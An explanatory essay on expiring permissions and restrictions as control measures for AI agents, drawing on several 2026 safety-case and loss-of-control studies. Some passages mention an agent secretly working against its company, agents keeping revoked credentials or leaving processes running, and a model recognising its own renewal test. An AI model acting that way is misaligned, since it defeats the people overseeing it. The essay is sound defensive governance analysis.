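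Srivastava applies expiry to the permission to run an AI system. A permission may not outlast the earliest hard expiry date of any evidence it depends on. It also has a maximum length, so it ends on whichever date comes first:

- the start date plus the maximum length
- the earliest expiry date among its evidence

Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days for the riskiest uses, where a system could cause serious harm and also has weak controls, outdated evidence or monitoring that may detect the harm too late. For other systems, the maximum is 180 days or a year. These numbers are illustrations, without data to support them. The rule doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it prevents a manager from extending the life of an old test by signing a new approval.

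When evidence is incomplete, a company may restrict a system instead of stopping it, but the restriction has to block the way serious harm could happen. In Srivastava's invented example, an agent that issues refunds handles only 5% of customer requests during a 30-day pilot. This limits how many bad refunds it can make, but an attacker could still trick it into making one. The pilot therefore also relies on a separate server that rejects refunds above a set limit, regardless of the model's output.

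### An agent that may propose but not merge

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products. The claim in the safety case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Any death or a loss of more than $10 million would count as unacceptable.

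The claim applies to a particular model version, the software around it and a set of permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the agent may still propose code but may not merge it into the shared product code until the company has repeated its tests. Programmers keep a useful tool, so they have less reason to press for a shortcut than if they lost the agent completely.

Barrett and colleagues have RobotCorp keep the claim current during the three months, and do not assume that nothing will change. Their safety case has no equivalent step for the day the three months run out, but RobotCorp could apply the same restriction then.

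Restricting the agent does nothing about code it has already written. Under the design, if RobotCorp confirms that the agent has been secretly working against it, the company suspends the agent and removes everything it has contributed since the last verified version. The company also audits the products it has shipped and recalls any that fail the audit. Some harmful code could still get through.

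Renewing a claim also doesn't cancel the risk from earlier periods. If RobotCorp renewed for ten years at exactly the permitted risk, the total chance of unacceptable harm would be about 0.4%. Across 100 such companies with independent risks, the chance of unacceptable harm at one or more of them would be about 33%.

RobotCorp has yet to gather the evidence for its new controls, so the decision in the example became whether to fund that work. The safety case is not an argument that the agent is ready for use.

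### A system that has outgrown its safeguards

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed coding agents that AI developers use internally. One of the hazards is that a model becomes more capable or works more independently than its safeguards allow for. The analysis sets requirements for three situations:

- Normally, the safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities.
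- If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.
- If losses have already occurred, the system must halt the model. People must then audit everything it did during the mismatch, repair the harm and validate the safeguards against the ability it showed, before it may resume.

Suppose a developer has tested its monitor on tasks of up to two hours, and a new model can work alone for a day. The developer can improve the monitor or limit the model to two-hour tasks. If the model has already damaged company systems during a day-long task, the developer has to halt it and carry out the audit.

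RobotCorp's design responds to changes that software can detect, such as a new version number, while the requirements in the hazard analysis depend on someone measuring what the model can do. A company has good reason to use both version checks and ability tests. A version check restricts a new model on its first day but doesn't detect a better way of prompting an old one. An ability test may detect that, but only when somebody runs it.

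Carlucci and colleagues also searched public policies and laws for the person who would impose a restriction. They found an executive with authority to allow temporary use before a full audit, but nobody named as having authority to reduce a model's use. Companies may have assigned that role privately. Expiry makes such a gap less dangerous because the restriction takes effect without anyone ordering it.

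The restriction also has to work in practice. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent that keeps an old access credential after someone reduces its official permissions, and processes that keep running after the agent that started them stops. Credentials that last an hour would limit the first problem, just as short-lived certificates limit the harm from a change of ownership.

### A timeline for one agent

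Suppose a shop permits its AI agent to answer customers' questions and to issue refunds of up to $100. Both permissions depend on a test showing that the agent can't open other customers' accounts. The refund permission also depends on a drill in which staff notice and stop faulty refunds. Each permission lasts at most 90 days.

| Day | What happens | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | The agent passes the account test, which is valid for 90 days | Nothing yet |
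| −4 | Staff pass the refund drill, which is valid for 60 days | Nothing yet |
| 0 | A manager authorises the agent | Answer questions and issue refunds |
| 35 | Software warns the manager and the testers that three weeks remain | The same |
| 49 | Nobody has repeated the drill, so software narrows the permissions | Answer questions and draft refunds for staff to approve |
| 56 | The drill result expires | Answer questions |
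| 76 | The account test expires | Nothing, and staff take over |

The 90-day maximum never applies here, because both pieces of evidence expire sooner. Suppose staff pass a new drill on day 52. The manager can restore refunds, but only until day 76, when the account test they also depend on expires. For a longer renewal, the company has to repeat both the drill and the test. If it switches to a new model on day 20, both results become invalid that day, and the agent stops until the testers have checked the new version.

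Between days 49 and 56, staff approve every refund. If they can't keep up, the company finds out while it still has a week to fix the problem. Software outside the agent's control imposes each restriction, so people need to act only if they want the agent to keep its permissions.

### What failing closed costs

If many agents' permissions expire on the same date, the agents could all stop at once, just as the Boeing 787's four generator control units could all shut down at the same moment. Companies can stagger the dates so that 900 agents with 90-day permissions need about ten renewals a day, instead of 900 on one day. If a company renews each permission after 60 days, its agents can keep working through a month-long fault in the renewal system. The certificate industry is phasing in its shorter limits over three years and has left itself room to change the later ones.

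Staggering the expiry dates doesn't help when agents depend on the same test and somebody finds a flaw in it, because all their permissions end at once. The company can retest the most important agents first and keep a simpler system ready to fill in for the others, but it can't avoid some interruption.

A sudden stop can also do damage. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a command that interrupts an operation between its destructive and constructive steps. For instance, an agent might have deleted old records but not yet written new ones. A planned expiry can avoid this if the agent stops accepting new jobs a few hours before the deadline and finishes those it has started.

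Protecting people who depend on the service is harder. A patient who relies on an agent for medication reminders still needs them after the agent's permission ends. The company can keep low-risk functions running, as the shop does, and have staff or simpler software take over the rest. This backup works only while the company still employs people who can do the job, so it has a lifetime assumption too. Where no substitute exists, somebody has to weigh the harm of stopping against the risk of continuing, rather than rely on a fixed date.

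Renewal may also become a formality. That is acceptable for web certificates, because a computer can repeat the whole check. Software can rerun many AI tests too, but a person still has to judge whether they are the right tests, and a manager with ten renewals a day may approve them all. Barrett and colleagues designed exercises to find out whether decision-makers understand what they are signing. In one, an expert plants an error in the safety case and sees whether the decision-maker finds it. They haven't yet tried the exercises. A company could also plant faulty renewal requests. If its manager approved 6 out of 20, the company would know that the renewals offered little protection.

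People who want the system to keep running will press for more time as the deadline approaches. Srivastava requires every exception to have a recorded reason, an approver and an end date. Granting an exception doesn't change the status of the evidence. For the most serious risks, the approver can't be the person who owns the product. A company could also make each extension at most half as long as the one before. If the first lasted 30 days, the total would stay under 60 days no matter how many extensions were granted.

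Unlike website operators, who can't change the rules that browsers enforce, AI companies can still rewrite their own rules. After several mistaken stops, people are also less likely to comply with a justified one.

### Why open weights can't expire

These designs depend on something the user doesn't control, such as a browser, a chip or a server that holds the permissions. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can copy the file and run it on their own machines without contacting the developer. The developer could add a date check to the accompanying software, but users could delete it or use other software. Training the model to refuse requests after a certain date wouldn't work reliably either, because the model gets the date from text that users can change, and further training could remove the refusal. A legal licence can expire, but people who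 ignore it can keep running the model.

Chip licences would help very little. Petrie's design counts clock cycles and doesn't identify which model is running, so a regulator could stop one model only by stopping everything else on the chip. Chips without the mechanism would be unaffected.

No later expiry can reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, so the developer needs evidence that will remain valid as other people improve the model. At Anthropic's rough estimate of a threefold gain each year, three years of improvements would increase effective compute 27-fold, far more than the margins in the early safety policies. A developer can gather better evidence by first offering the model through its own servers, under a permission that expires, and publishing the weights later.

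Access to an open model can still expire where someone other than the user controls it. A hosting company can stop offering the model, and a business that builds an agent with it can set end dates for the agent's tools and accounts. Someone who runs the model privately faces neither limit, so society has to rely on protections outside the model, such as fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. An open model's permanence also benefits people who depend on it, because the developer can't cut them off.

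### Fixed dates or continuous judgement

Critics of fixed expiry dates can argue that a team should instead watch the system continuously, react on the day something changes, and otherwise leave it alone. A 90-day permission lasts too long if the system changes after a week, and renewing it wastes effort if nothing has changed. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 partly to avoid rushed tests.

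But continuous judgement can drift. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might gradually add exceptions to an agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review process as the agent writes more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all weaken the controls. A fixed expiry date makes people look at the combined result, though the renewal process can drift in the same way.

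A company can use both, so the practical question is how much a fixed date adds to continuous monitoring. Suppose a permission becomes unsafe at a random point during a period of T days. Monitoring notices immediately with probability d, and the renewal test catches whatever monitoring missed. On average, the unsafe permission then stays in force for:

(1 − d) × T / 2

With 90-day permissions and monitoring that catches 80% of problems, a problem lasts 9 days on average. If the permissions had no end date and people took an average of a year to find the problems that monitoring missed, the average would be 73 days. With monitoring that catches 99%, the average is about half a day for 90-day permissions and less than four days for permissions with no end date. A company might reasonably decide that this difference doesn't justify four renewals a year.

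Under this calculation, fixed dates are better if monitoring misses many problems that the renewal tests find. If monitoring and renewal rely on the same test, and the model has learned to recognise it, renewal will find nothing new.

Companies could test whether fixed expiry dates work better than continuous review. They could randomly assign half of a group of similar low-risk systems to 90-day expiry and the other half to continuous review, and secretly introduce the same harmless faults into both halves. They would compare how long the faults lasted, how many hours of service people lost and how much staff time each approach took. If scheduled renewals rarely found a fault that continuous review had missed, the case for fixed dates would be weak.

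Srivastava has proposed two related studies, but nobody has run either. One would test whether teams can keep the necessary records at an acceptable cost and whether the records ever change a decision. The other would compare the rules with expert judgement to see whether the rules block unsupported decisions without blocking many sound ones.
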